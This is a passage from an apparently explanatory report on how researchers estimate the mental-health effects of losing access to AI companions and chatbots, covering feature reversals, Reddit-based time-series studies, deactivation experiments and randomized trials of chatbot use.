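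0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 SD

Researchers could estimate the effect on teenagers who actually lost access by dividing 0.12 by 0.6, the share who lost it. They would need to know that share and be confident that the ban had no effect on the rest. The share may be hard to measure, because teenagers who lied to a company about their age may not be candid with researchers either.

### When the feature comes back

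Replika removed and later restored erotic role-play, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4o. Each company created a reversal design, in which researchers observe people with something, without it, and with it again. If wellbeing falls at the removal and recovers at the return, coincidence is a less likely explanation, because another cause would have to appear and disappear on the same two dates.

A recovery of this kind would be good evidence of an access effect only if it were faster than among similar people who did not get the feature back, because an acute reaction fades anyway. Replika's restoration of role-play offers no good comparison group. The only users it excluded had joined on or after 1 February and had role-play for a couple of days at most. Some eligible users may have turned down the old version, but they probably differed from those who took it.

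The result also depends on how long the interruption lasts. In the invented example, the acute reaction takes 12 points off at first and halves every seven days. It would still be taking off about 9 points at a return after three days, but only about 0.1 points at a return after 49 days, the time Replika's users waited.

| Invented case | Score without the companion, day 3 | Rise if it returns on day 3 | Score without the companion, day 49 | Rise if it returns on day 49 |
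|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting benefit | 49 | 11 | 58 | 2 |
| Maintained benefit | 41 | 19 | 50 | 10 |
| Dependence | 35 | 25 | 44 | 16 |

This assumes that everyone returns to 60. After three days, much of the rise is relief from the acute reaction, so a quick return like GPT-4o's would greatly overstate the effect of access. Replika's seven-week interval would have given a better estimate if anyone had measured the same users throughout.

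Even a perfect estimate could not distinguish a maintained benefit from dependence, because neither the size of a fall after a shutdown nor the size of a rise shows how users would have fared if they had never started using the companion.

A lasting benefit would hardly show up in a reversal test. Someone who has learned to confide in friends with the companion's help keeps most of that gain when the companion is withdrawn, so she has little to recover when it is restored. Researchers who expected a large drop and rebound might conclude that the companion had never helped her much.

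Anger, money and a changed personality make even the access effect hard to estimate from these events. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, protesters regained the model and also succeeded in changing the company's decision. Records of use could help separate these two sources of satisfaction, because someone who campaigned for GPT-4o but seldom opened it afterwards probably cared more about having the choice than about using the model. Replika's subscribers regained something they had paid for, so their relief could be partly financial. Distress among free users would be better evidence of attachment, because they had no subscription to be angry about.

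The change in Replika's personality is harder to account for. Restoring the old version brought back both the erotic role-play and the earlier manner, so any recovery among users could not show which of the two they had missed. Luka would have had to restore one without the other to find out.

Restoring a feature may also not restore everything users had. Users who have lost a companion once know that it can happen again, and an emotional conversation with the restored GPT-4o could be switched to another model. If people recovered only to 55, the rise would understate what they had lost. The ChatGPT figures that Boles reports have a related problem, because GPT-4o was available again for most of the 30 days after GPT-5's launch. The 33% figure for negative posts therefore combines a few days of loss with several weeks of partial restoration.

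Teenagers who lost open-ended chat under Character.AI's ban in November 2025 become old enough to use it again when they turn 18, some within days and others after years. Researchers could compare those who have just turned 18 with those who will do so in a few weeks. Nobody chooses their birthday, and the two groups would differ little in age or in how long ago they lost access, although turning 18 also brings other freedoms. The comparison would estimate the effect of having access long after the initial distress of losing it had passed.

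## Measuring many disruptions with online posts

Most studies of companion loss concern one company, so their findings may reflect that company's conduct as much as the loss itself. Do and colleagues looked for a pattern across many companies, using 30 disruptions on 19 platforms. Their statistical analysis covered 19 of the 30 disruptions, those with a clear starting date and enough discussion on Reddit. When one of these disruptions began, the odds that a forum post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% on average, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%.

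For each event, they collected posts and comments from Reddit forums devoted to the platform, from 90 days before the event to 14 days after it. This came to 7.1 million posts and comments (both called posts below) from 44 forums. They also collected posts from the same periods in three control forums, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to see what else might have been affecting people at the time.

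### How a post becomes a number

Do and colleagues used classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to find posts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts or loneliness. Earlier researchers had built the classifier for suicidal thoughts by comparing posts from r/SuicideWatch with ordinary posts from elsewhere on Reddit, so it flags posts whose words and short phrases are typical of r/SuicideWatch. The classifiers for anxiety, stress and depression work the same way, and in tests they sorted about 90% of new posts correctly. The forum's rate of anxiety on a given day, for example, is the share of that day's posts that the anxiety classifier flags.

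To measure grief, Do and colleagues used a list of words and phrases typical of grief forums, each with one score for pleasantness and another for emotional intensity. They averaged these scores over each day's posts.

*Psychosocial Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Saha, Torous and colleagues, 2020) applied the same four mental health classifiers to tweets. Human coders largely agreed with the classifiers about which posts expressed distress, but noted that the classifiers also flag posts offering support or asking for advice. The classifier for suicidal expression may therefore have counted posts in which Replika forum moderators linked to suicide prevention hotlines. One tweet flagged for both anxiety and stress came from someone "sick and tired" of the coronavirus, and a post from a user who is sick and tired of an update could be flagged the same way. The stress classifier flagged almost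 19% of American tweets in spring 2019, before the pandemic, so it probably picks up many everyday complaints.

Small errors matter most when the thing being measured is rare. Suppose that 10 posts in 1,000 really express suicidal thoughts, and that the classifier catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the other 990. It flags about 29 posts, 20 of them by mistake. A rise of 11.5% in the odds would add about three flagged posts. These could come from three or four more posts that really express suicidal thoughts, an increase of over a third, or just from the error rate rising from 2% to 2.3% because people were using more dramatic language about an app.

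Recognizing illness in the person who wrote the post is even harder. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues tested classifiers meant to identify people with schizophrenia. Those trained on public Twitter data did well on similar data but poorly on patients with a clinical diagnosis. The worst relied on followers of a schizophrenia organization's account, who can include carers and professionals. Forums such as r/SuicideWatch may also attract people who want to help.

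Do and colleagues describe their results as changes in what a community expresses, not as diagnoses. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) recommends checking such indirect signals against an established clinical measure, at least for some participants. Researchers could ask a few hundred forum members to complete a loneliness scale before and after an update, then check whether their scores change with the forum's daily rate.

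### The equation behind the estimates

An interrupted time series compares a measure after a dated event with a projection of its earlier trend. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) uses Italy's ban on smoking in public places as an example. After the ban began in January 2005, hospital admissions for acute coronary events were 11% lower than projected.

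For a single disruption, the equation used by Do and colleagues is

expected level on day t = α + βt + λx + θD + ψDt

The day of the disruption is day 0, and earlier days have negative numbers. The baseline, α, combines the platform's usual level with an adjustment for the particular event. The prior trend, β, is the daily rise or fall already under way. The variable x is the same measure in the control forums on that day, and λ is how closely the companion forum tends to follow them. If alarming news makes people anxious everywhere, this term should account for that part of the rise.

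The sum α + βt + λx is the level researchers would expect if nothing had happened to the companion. D is 0 before the disruption and 1 from day 0 on, so the last two terms apply only afterwards. The jump, θ, is the immediate difference from the expected level, and ψ is the daily change in that difference.

Counting days from the disruption makes θ easy to interpret. The smoking-ban tutorial's original formula multiplied the change in slope by the time since the start of the data, which Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected in a corrigendum. With the original formula and 90 days of earlier data, a jump of 0.056 that shrinks by 0.0038 a day would appear as 0.056 + 90 × 0.0038 = 0.398. Reading that figure as the jump would overstate it sevenfold.

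For the five measures that are shares of posts, the "level" is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 5% of posts are anxious, the odds are 5/95, or 0.0526. A jump of θ in the level multiplies the odds by e^θ.

Daily rates in one forum are noisy, so Do and colleagues estimated all 19 events together. They assumed that the jumps vary around a common average, after allowing for four characteristics of each event. Their model pulls the estimate for an event with erratic data toward that average, which limits the influence of an extreme result in one small forum. The main results therefore describe a hypothetical event with average characteristics.

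The control forums remove the influence of outside events, but they do not provide K, the wellbeing of people who keep their companion, because someone who discusses films on Reddit may never have had a companion. A forum for a similar companion that did not change would be a closer match.

### What rose, and by how much

| Measure | Average jump | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Odds up 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
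| Suicidal expression | Odds up 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| Stress | Odds up 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Intensity of grief words | Up 0.23 SD | −0.13 to 0.58 SD |

If 5% of a forum's posts are anxious, a 10.1% rise in the odds brings that share to about 5.5%. In a forum with 1,000 posts a day, that means 55 anxious posts instead of 50, with an interval from barely more than 50 to about 60. Depression and loneliness showed no clear jump for the average event.

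The SD for grief measures how much a forum's daily average varied before the disruption, not how much people differed from each other. This means 0.23 SD here is not comparable with 0.23 SD in a trial that measured people's loneliness on a scale.

Two of the four intervals include zero. Do and colleagues kept those results because they controlled the false sign rate, the expected share of reported effects that point in the wrong direction, at 5% for the whole set. An individual result can have a higher chance than that of pointing in the wrong direction. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is roughly a 4% chance that suicidal expression actually fell and a 10% chance that the intensity of grief words fell.

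The intervals may also be too narrow, because the equation has no term for autocorrelation, the tendency of measurements on neighbouring days to resemble each other. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn about this and say researchers should check for it and adjust if it remains. People on a forum can argue about one update for a week, so seven days of posts may contain much less information than seven independent observations. The lower ends of the anxiety and stress intervals are so close to zero that a modest correction could move them below it.

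The average jump is probably too large, because the list leaves out partial changes that drew no complaints. Suppose companies make 40 changes, of which 10 raise anxious expression by 10% and draw complaints, while the other 30 have no effect and draw none. The average effect of a change is 2.5%, but a study of only the 10 that drew complaints would find 10%. The results are therefore a better guide to the effects of changes that upset users than to the effects of companion changes in general.

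Uncertain dates could bias the jump the other way. Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead, so if researchers dated the event from the closure, distress in that week would count as "before" the event. Do and colleagues used one date for each event and did not model announcements or reversals separately.

### Who is posting after the event

A disruption can change who chooses to post on Reddit, whereas a person with a heart attack goes to hospital whether or not he has an opinion about smoking bans. On the Replika forums, for example, the number of posts quadrupled after the February 2023 update.

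Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a day, 50 of them anxious. After an update, its regular members post exactly as before, but people who seldom post add another 200 posts, 16 of them anxious. The anxious share rises from 5% to 5.5% (66 out of 1,200), which matches the average jump in the study, even though nobody has become more anxious.

The share can also rise because members write fewer cheerful posts. If they share 90 fewer stories and pictures a day while everyone discusses the update, the same 50 anxious posts make up 5.5% of the remaining 910. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) tracked the daily share of each topic, as well as emotional tone, on a forum for AI relationships around the launch of GPT-5. Doing the same for all 19 events would help show whether people were writing more distressed posts or fewer of the others.

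A changing mix of users can even reverse a trend. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) reports that the average Reddit comment became shorter over the years, even though users who joined in any given year wrote longer comments over time after an initial drop. Newer users wrote shorter comments and greatly outnumbered older ones. Likewise, the average post on a forum could become more distressed while each regular member was recovering.

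New posters can also make distress among regular members harder to detect. If the 200 extra posts were mostly technical complaints and only four were anxious, the share of anxious posts would fall from 5% to 4.5%, even if some regular members felt slightly worse.

### Which disruptions had larger jumps

Do and colleagues rated each event on four yes-or-no questions. Did the change remove or severely restrict something that supported the relationship? Did it affect especially vulnerable users, such as children? Did the company fail to explain it adequately in advance? Did the company fail to offer practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using an old model? Two researchers answered independently, using only information available by the time of the change, so their ratings did not depend on how upset users became.

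Two of the characteristics were associated with larger immediate jumps. The percentages compare the jump in odds after events with the characteristic to the jump after events without it.

| Measure | Extra jump when something supporting the relationship was lost | Extra jump when the company gave no practical help |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal expression | 45.6% (10% to 91%) | No clear difference |
| Loneliness | 35.2% (3% to 77%) | 49.2% (7% to 108%) |
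| Stress | 12.3% (−1% to 28%) | No clear difference |
| Depression | 9.7% (−1% to 21%) | 7.7% (−3% to 19%) |

The intervals are wide because there were few events to compare. Only 8 of the original 30 left intact the functions that supported the relationship, and only 8 came with practical help. Do and colleagues analysed 19 of the 30 but did not identify them, so the comparison groups may be even smaller.

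Events that left the relationship's functions intact were listed only if they provoked complaints, while complete losses of a companion were listed either way. This difference should, if anything, have narrowed the gap in the middle column. The jumps were still larger after relational losses, which makes the finding somewhat more believable.

But if the 19 events had the same mix of event types as the full 30, the estimates imply that the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 23% after relational losses and fell by about 15% after the other events. A clumsy model update seems unlikely to make people less suicidal. The other events probably prompted many technical complaints, which made personal posts a smaller share of the forum. In that case, part of the 45.6% reflects what people were discussing rather than how they felt.

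The grief scores are also hard to interpret. After relational losses, grief words became more intense but also more pleasant, each by more than half a standard deviation. Affectionate farewells might produce this pattern, so pleasant language doesn't necessarily mean that people felt relieved.

Practical help is the characteristic companies can most easily change. Loneliness jumped less when they provided it, but they did not provide it at random. A company that lets users export their conversations may also treat them better in other ways, or have more time to plan. The study is a reason to offer and test such help, but it does not establish how much loneliness the help prevents.

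Poor communication made no clear difference to the immediate jumps. Expressions of depression then rose about 1.4% a day faster than after well-explained events, but the interval for this difference also includes zero. Vulnerable users showed no clear difference from others either, but this is weak evidence that they cope as well. Only nine of the 30 events directly affected vulnerable groups, and the young children who lost their Moxie robots were unlikely to post about it on Reddit.

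### What two weeks of posts can show

Do and colleagues estimate that, after the initial jump of 0.0560, stress fell by 0.0038 a day relative to its earlier trend. At that rate the jump would disappear after 0.0560 / 0.0038 = 14.7 days, just beyond the end of the data. This is compatible with an acute reaction that fades in about two weeks, but the interval for the daily change runs from −0.0099 to 0.0017, so the extra stress could also have disappeared in about six days or kept growing.

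The equation's straight line also cannot hold for long, because by day 30 it would put stress as far below its expected level as it was above it on day 0. For the average event, the slopes for anxiety and suicidal expression did not clearly change, so the data do not show whether these reactions had begun to fade.

People can also stop writing about a loss before they stop feeling it. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), Dai, Garcia and colleagues treat the forum's posts as a record of what users thought worth posting at the time. Posts about programming with ChatGPT became rarer, perhaps because it had become routine or the discussion had moved to specialized forums. A user still grieving on day 14 may likewise have nothing new to say, or may have left a forum that reminds her of the companion.

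The study is therefore stronger evidence that disruptions provoke an acute reaction than evidence of how long that reaction lasts. Anxious and stressed language became more common across disruptions with different causes on different platforms, so the reaction does not seem limited to Replika or GPT-4o. How many people felt worse, and by how much, remains unknown.

The posts contain even less information about lasting benefit. The forum's rate before the event comes from people who had a companion, so it cannot stand in for N, the wellbeing of similar people who never had one. The rate afterwards mixes posts from people who lost something with posts from people who did not, and the data end before former users could have settled at L. Two weeks of distress would be consistent with either lasting benefit or dependence.

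Collecting posts from the same forums for a year would not solve this, because people who had recovered would be among the least likely to keep posting there. Researchers would have to follow individual accounts across the rest of Reddit. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* for 1,984 people who had begun posting about Replika. They compared these people with similar Reddit users, including some who had never posted about AI assistants, over the year before and the year after each person's first post in a Replika forum. Some people may have first posted there in February 2023 because of the update, which would mix the effects of using a companion with those of losing part of one.

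The same method could start from the day a service closed. Researchers could take accounts active in the Soulmate forum, match them with accounts whose posts had been equally lonely but had never mentioned a companion, and compare what both groups wrote elsewhere on Reddit a year later. The result would still depend on classifiers and on who kept posting, but it would at least estimate the legacy effect.

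## Experiments that remove access at random

Online posts about a loss come from people who chose to write about it. In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit users first and then randomly choose who gives up a technology, so people who barely notice the loss count as much as people who are heartbroken. Comparing users who keep access with those who lose it estimates the access effect, K − L.

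No published experiment appears to have taken an AI companion away from a randomly chosen group of its users. The method comes from research on social media, and Zhao and colleagues have since applied it to ChatGPT.

### Leaving Facebook before an election

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,897 participants through advertisements shown to 1.9 million Facebook users. Some participants deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported higher wellbeing. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than they otherwise would have.

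Participants still said they had missed Facebook, Allcott told the American Economic Association, and they wanted an average of $180 to stay off it for a month. After a month without it, they valued it only $14 to $18 less. People can therefore miss something, put a high price on it and still be slightly happier without it. The same could be true of the Americans who expect to miss talking to AI about personal matters.

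In 2020, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a much larger study. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025; published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2026) describes its two parallel experiments. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users through invitations that Meta placed at the top of people's feeds. All of them spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week.

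The researchers randomly offered 27% of participants $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the presidential election. They offered the rest $25 to stay away for only the first of those weeks, so the experiments measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

Paying the control group to leave for a week meant that everyone went through the same procedure and could see themselves as part of a study about giving up social media. If only one group had deactivated, its members would have known that the researchers were interested in them and might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People who learned that they were in the control group might also have lost interest and dropped out.

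After the election, the researchers asked how often in the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into one score. The longer break improved this score by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. The Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political.

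Some participants let the researchers track their phone use. Among them, Facebook users spent 37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but only 9 fewer minutes on apps overall. Instagram users spent 20 fewer minutes a day on Instagram and used nearly all of that time on other apps instead. If their mood did improve, extra time with friends is therefore an unlikely reason. Allcott and colleagues think the experience of using Instagram, compared with using other apps, matters more.

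A deactivation experiment compares a technology with whatever people do instead. A man who spends his evenings without his AI companion on TikTok may fare quite differently from one who spends them at his brother's house, and the estimated effect of access averages over both outcomes.

The researchers also analysed their data as if there had been no experiment, comparing people who used the platforms more with people who used them less, and following the same people over time. The results were wrong in unpredictable directions, sometimes suggesting harm where the experiment found benefit, or the reverse. Most long-term research on companions relies on such methods. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, for example, 108 of the 439 people who answered twice had stopped using chatbots by the second survey. But nobody had assigned them to stop, so comparing them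 with those who continued could be just as misleading.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford University, had worked on earlier studies of AI companionship. She told Dolan (2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*) that companionship is only a small part of how people use AI assistants, and that the effects of more mundane uses were still unsettled. Many experiments had also given AI to new users, but her team wanted to know what sustained use does.

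Zhao and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and invited 1,250 who met their criteria. These people used ChatGPT as their main AI assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, had done so for at least a month, browsed mainly with Chrome, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The final sample was 625 people.

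Between May and July 2026, the researchers assigned 306 of them to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. They balanced the groups by how heavily people used ChatGPT and how old their accounts were. As in the Facebook study, both groups had to stop for some time.

A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes those held on a phone. The researchers would have learned that a participant had used another company's chatbot on a phone only if the participant told them. People who complied received $80 for two weeks or $5.71 for one day, and everyone could earn another $22.25 by answering the surveys. OpenAI's mental health grant programme helped pay participants, but the company had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

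Among people who completed the final survey of the break, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had complied fully. The main results compare the groups as assigned, including people who broke the rules, so they probably understate the effect of a complete break.

| | Facebook | Instagram | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 19,857 | 15,585 | 625 |
| Long break | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 14 days |
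| Control group's break | 1 week | 1 week | 1 day |
| Payment for the long break | $150 | $150 | $80 |
| Main effect of the long break | Emotional state 0.060 SD better | Emotional state 0.041 SD better | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower |
| Dropped out before the final survey of the experiment | 10% | 13% | 20% |

The researchers measured loneliness with the UCLA scale before the break and four times during it. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, equal to one point on a scale with an SD of 10 points.

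The two-week group also reported in-person interactions more often (by 0.18 SD) and felt more supported by others (by 0.10 SD). In short daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people, and the gap widened as the break went on. The gap in time spent socializing widened too, although the average gap over the whole break was not statistically significant. The group did not work noticeably more or less. There was no clear effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing.

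### Whether displacement explains the change

If people randomly assigned to lose their AI companion see other people more than those who keep it, the companion was probably replacing some of that contact. This is stronger evidence of displacement than a survey can provide, because random assignment makes lonely people equally likely to be in either group. But the experiment doesn't show exactly how the companion displaces contact.

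In answers to an open question, about 42% of the two-week group described better social interactions, another 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. Only 8% mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe from a relative. A similar share mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. These answers do not suggest that most participants replaced the chatbot with people, though some may have asked a colleague for advice without mentioning it.

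The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. They tested whether people's social lives one week into the break helped explain their loneliness at the end. Extra time spent socializing accounted for a reduction in loneliness of about 0.03 SD, and greater satisfaction with social life for about 0.05 SD. The two estimates come from separate models and may overlap, so they should not be added.

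This analysis was exploratory, and both estimates could be close to zero. It is also less reliable than the main result, because the researchers assigned the break at random but not the socializing. Participants who already felt less lonely after a week may have gone out more as a result. A new friend or a good week at work could also have improved both a participant's social life and their later loneliness score.

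Loneliness fell further among people with older ChatGPT accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of their day. If so, experiments that give a chatbot to new users for a few weeks could miss an effect that takes years to build up. However, the researchers could not randomly assign account age, and early adopters may differ in other ways, such as being of a different age, working in different occupations or having more colleagues to turn to.

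The effect of stopping did not depend on how much time people had spent on ChatGPT each day. This counts against the simplest version of displacement, in which every hour with AI takes an hour from other people, because the heaviest users should then have gained the most from stopping. However, participants' estimates of their daily use may have been too inaccurate to reveal a pattern. A single habit, such as asking ChatGPT instead of the person at the next desk, may also matter more than the number of minutes.

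### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

By the end of the break, 14% of the two-week group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. One reason may be that the two-week group was offered a bonus 14 times as large. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, the long break paid six times as much as the short one, but the dropout rates differed by only about two percentage points.

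Unequal dropout can create a false effect. Suppose that the break did nothing for loneliness, and that people who left the two-week group were just like those who stayed. The experiment would still find a difference of 0.10 SD if the people who left the one-day group had become about 0.4 SD less lonely than those who stayed:

0.26 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10 SD

That might happen if people stopped answering surveys because their social lives had picked up. That difference is large, though, and a smaller one would explain only part of the result. Dropout could also mislead if the people who felt most isolated without AI left the two-week group.

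In their main analysis, Zhao and colleagues handled missing answers by using whatever dropouts had answered before leaving. An additional analysis gave more weight to finishers who resembled the dropouts, and its results were similar. Neither method can correct for a reason for leaving that the surveys did not record, such as a new relationship that began in the second week.

Another concern is the sample size, which the researchers chose to detect a difference of at least 0.3 SD, three times what they found. Measuring loneliness repeatedly made the estimate more precise than a single survey would have, but its 95% interval still runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The effect of the break may therefore have been close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

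A statistically significant estimate from an imprecise study is also likely to be too large. With an interval this wide, an estimate would have to be about 0.09 SD or more to be significant. If the true effect were a reduction of 0.05 SD, the experiment would have about a one in five chance of finding a significant reduction, and any significant estimate would overstate the effect by at least three quarters.

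Something similar may have happened in research on social media. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated improvement ranged from 0.02 SD in a study of 151 people to 0.47 SD in one of 140, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. The experiments with Meta, each with more than 13,000 people in the final survey, found smaller improvements of 0.06 and 0.04 SD. A larger ChatGPT experiment might likewise find a smaller effect.

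The researchers also tested several main outcomes, and only loneliness clearly improved during the break. The more outcomes a study tests, the more likely one is to improve by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation here because the improvements in social support and in-person contact fit a fall in loneliness. The researchers had originally planned to compare only the first and last surveys. That comparison, adjusted for dropout, showed an effect similar in size and direction.

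Participants knew that they had given up AI, and someone who believes that chatbots isolate people might report feeling less lonely because she expects to. Giving the control group a one-day break made the purpose of the study harder to guess, but participants still knew how long their own break was. However, people who expected a break to do them good would probably have reported better moods as well, and the two-week group did not clearly do so.

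### Two weeks after the break

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered a follow-up survey. Loneliness was 0.16 SD lower in the two-week group than in the one-day group, after adjusting for scores before the experiment. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, though neither difference had been clear when the break ended.

The effect on loneliness averaged 0.10 SD across the surveys during the break and was 0.16 SD (interval roughly 0.03 to 0.30) in one later survey of fewer people. Chance could easily account for the difference, so the effect did not necessarily grow.

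By the time of the follow-up, both groups could use AI again. The follow-up therefore compared current users who had recently taken a long break with current users who had taken a short one, and measured neither the access effect nor the legacy effect.

People in the two-week group reported spending 0.43 SD less time with AI than those in the one-day group. If these reports are accurate, many of them were still on a partial break. Their lower loneliness might then have come from using less AI at the time, and might disappear once they returned to their old habits. The 2018 Facebook experiment has the same problem, since its participants also used Facebook less afterwards.

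But the self-reports may not be accurate. The researchers could check actual use for the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records. Among them, people in the two-week group spent an average of 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT during those two weeks than during the two weeks before the experiment. The difference from the one-day group was far from statistically significant. The records cover only about half of the original participants and only one AI service, so they don't prove that the self-reports were wrong.

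If participants exaggerated how little AI they were using, perhaps to seem consistent after being paid to avoid it, they may have skewed their answers about loneliness too. If they told the truth, they hadn't returned to their normal AI use when the groups were compared. Either possibility weakens the claim that the benefit of a break lasts after people resume using AI. The claim is stronger if people who got used to asking colleagues for advice during the break continued to do so, because their lower AI use would then be part of the way the benefit lasted.

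### From ChatGPT to companions

Of Zhao's participants, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Relationships and personal reflection made up about 3% of the topics in the collected conversations. Most participants therefore lost a productivity tool, and some replaced it by talking to people. People who lose access to an AI companion also lose company, and they might not have anyone else to provide it.

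Removal could even have the opposite effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companions, describes experimental evidence that talking to a companion relieves loneliness more than talking to an assistant built for tasks. Someone who gives up that relief might become lonelier, even if the companion had also been taking time away from her friends. The access effect combines the relief and the lost time with friends, and the ChatGPT experiment cannot show which would be larger for companion users.

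Studies closer to the subject lack either random assignment or removal. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned companion users to different updates, but the updates were imaginary. In one experiment, they had to exclude 116 of 418 recruits who turned out not to use companion apps, even though everyone had passed a screening survey two days earlier. A removal experiment that included such people would underestimate the effect of removal, because they had no companion to lose.

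*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study in South Korea, followed people who relied on chatbots at work as they went without them for four days. The study had no control group and only ten participants in the final analysis, and the researchers deliberately left emotional reliance out of the screening questionnaire. They also told participants that they could quit if they couldn't continue without AI. An experiment with companion users would probably need a similar rule, and the people who quit might be those most affected by the loss.

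Such an experiment would include only people willing to give up their companion, which would distort its results. Everyone in the ChatGPT experiment had agreed to stop using it for $40 a week. Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, might have refused that offer. Suppose that 80% of companion users would accept it and feel no different without their companion, while the other 20% would refuse and would become lonelier by 0.5 SD if they lost it. The experiment would find no effect, although a shutdown would raise average loneliness across all users by 0.1 SD.

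A shutdown also affects all users at once. Allcott and colleagues warn that their results might not hold if many users left Facebook together, because someone who leaves alone loses contact with those who stay. A companion's value to its user doesn't depend on other users in that way, but many former Soulmate users supported one another in online forums. Someone who loses a companion in an experiment would grieve alone, though they would have the comfort of knowing when it would return.

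Two weeks would also be a short time to study the loss of a companion. In the invented example where the acute reaction starts at 12 points and halves about every seven days, the reaction averages about 6.5 points over the first two weeks. Users with a lasting benefit have an access effect of only 2 points once they have settled. An experiment that averaged their scores over a two-week break, as Zhao and colleagues did with loneliness, would put the access effect at about 8.5 points because it would include the acute reaction.

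## Trials and long-term studies of companion use

Several research teams have done the reverse of a deactivation experiment by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot for days or weeks. While these people have access to the chatbot, comparing them with a group that never received one estimates the total effect, K − N. After the trial ends and the chatbot is withdrawn, the same two groups provide L and N. Researchers could estimate the legacy effect by sending everyone one more questionnaire a few months later.

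Such a follow-up tests withdrawal only if participants can no longer use the chatbot. Otherwise, the group is a mixture of current and former users.

Four papers describe the main trials. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and three colleagues, 2024) includes a one-week experiment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which people used ChatGPT for four weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compares Replika with word games. The largest project, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), included two trials with a total of 3,534 people.

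| Trial | Participants and task | Last measure of wellbeing | Had the chatbot gone by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 676 finishers, who chatted daily for a week or only rated their loneliness | Day 7 | No |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days | End of week 4 | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, who used Replika or played word games for 21 days | Four weeks after the trial | No, they could keep using Replika |
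| Kirk and colleagues, repeated use | 2,028 people, who chatted every weekday for four weeks | Final session | No |
| Kirk and colleagues, single use | 1,506 people, who took part in one session | About a month later | Yes |

The only people researchers questioned after their access to the chatbot had certainly ended were those who had used it in a single session, so they had very little to lose.

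### Relief after each conversation

Before their one-week experiment, De Freitas and his colleagues ran one that lasted 15 minutes. Participants talked to a chatbot, talked to a stranger, watched YouTube or sat alone doing nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to the chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a stranger. Both falls were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Loneliness rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among people who did nothing, and the small fall in the YouTube group could have been due to chance.

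The chatbot group had only 54 people and the stranger group 46, so the similarity of the two results is less certain than it looks. The researchers also excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, although the results held when they included them.

In the one-week experiment, people rated their loneliness before and after a daily conversation, and the companion reduced it consistently over the week. Schoenberger quotes Hermann, a marketing scholar who was not involved, describing the finding as "momentary relief from loneliness", which is fair because people gave the second rating minutes after the chat.

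The app stayed locked until the next day's session, so from day 2 each "before" score followed about a day without the chatbot. In a sense, the experiment contained six very short withdrawals. But participants knew they would get the chatbot back at the next session, and a day is too short to distinguish a lasting benefit from a good mood left over from the previous day.

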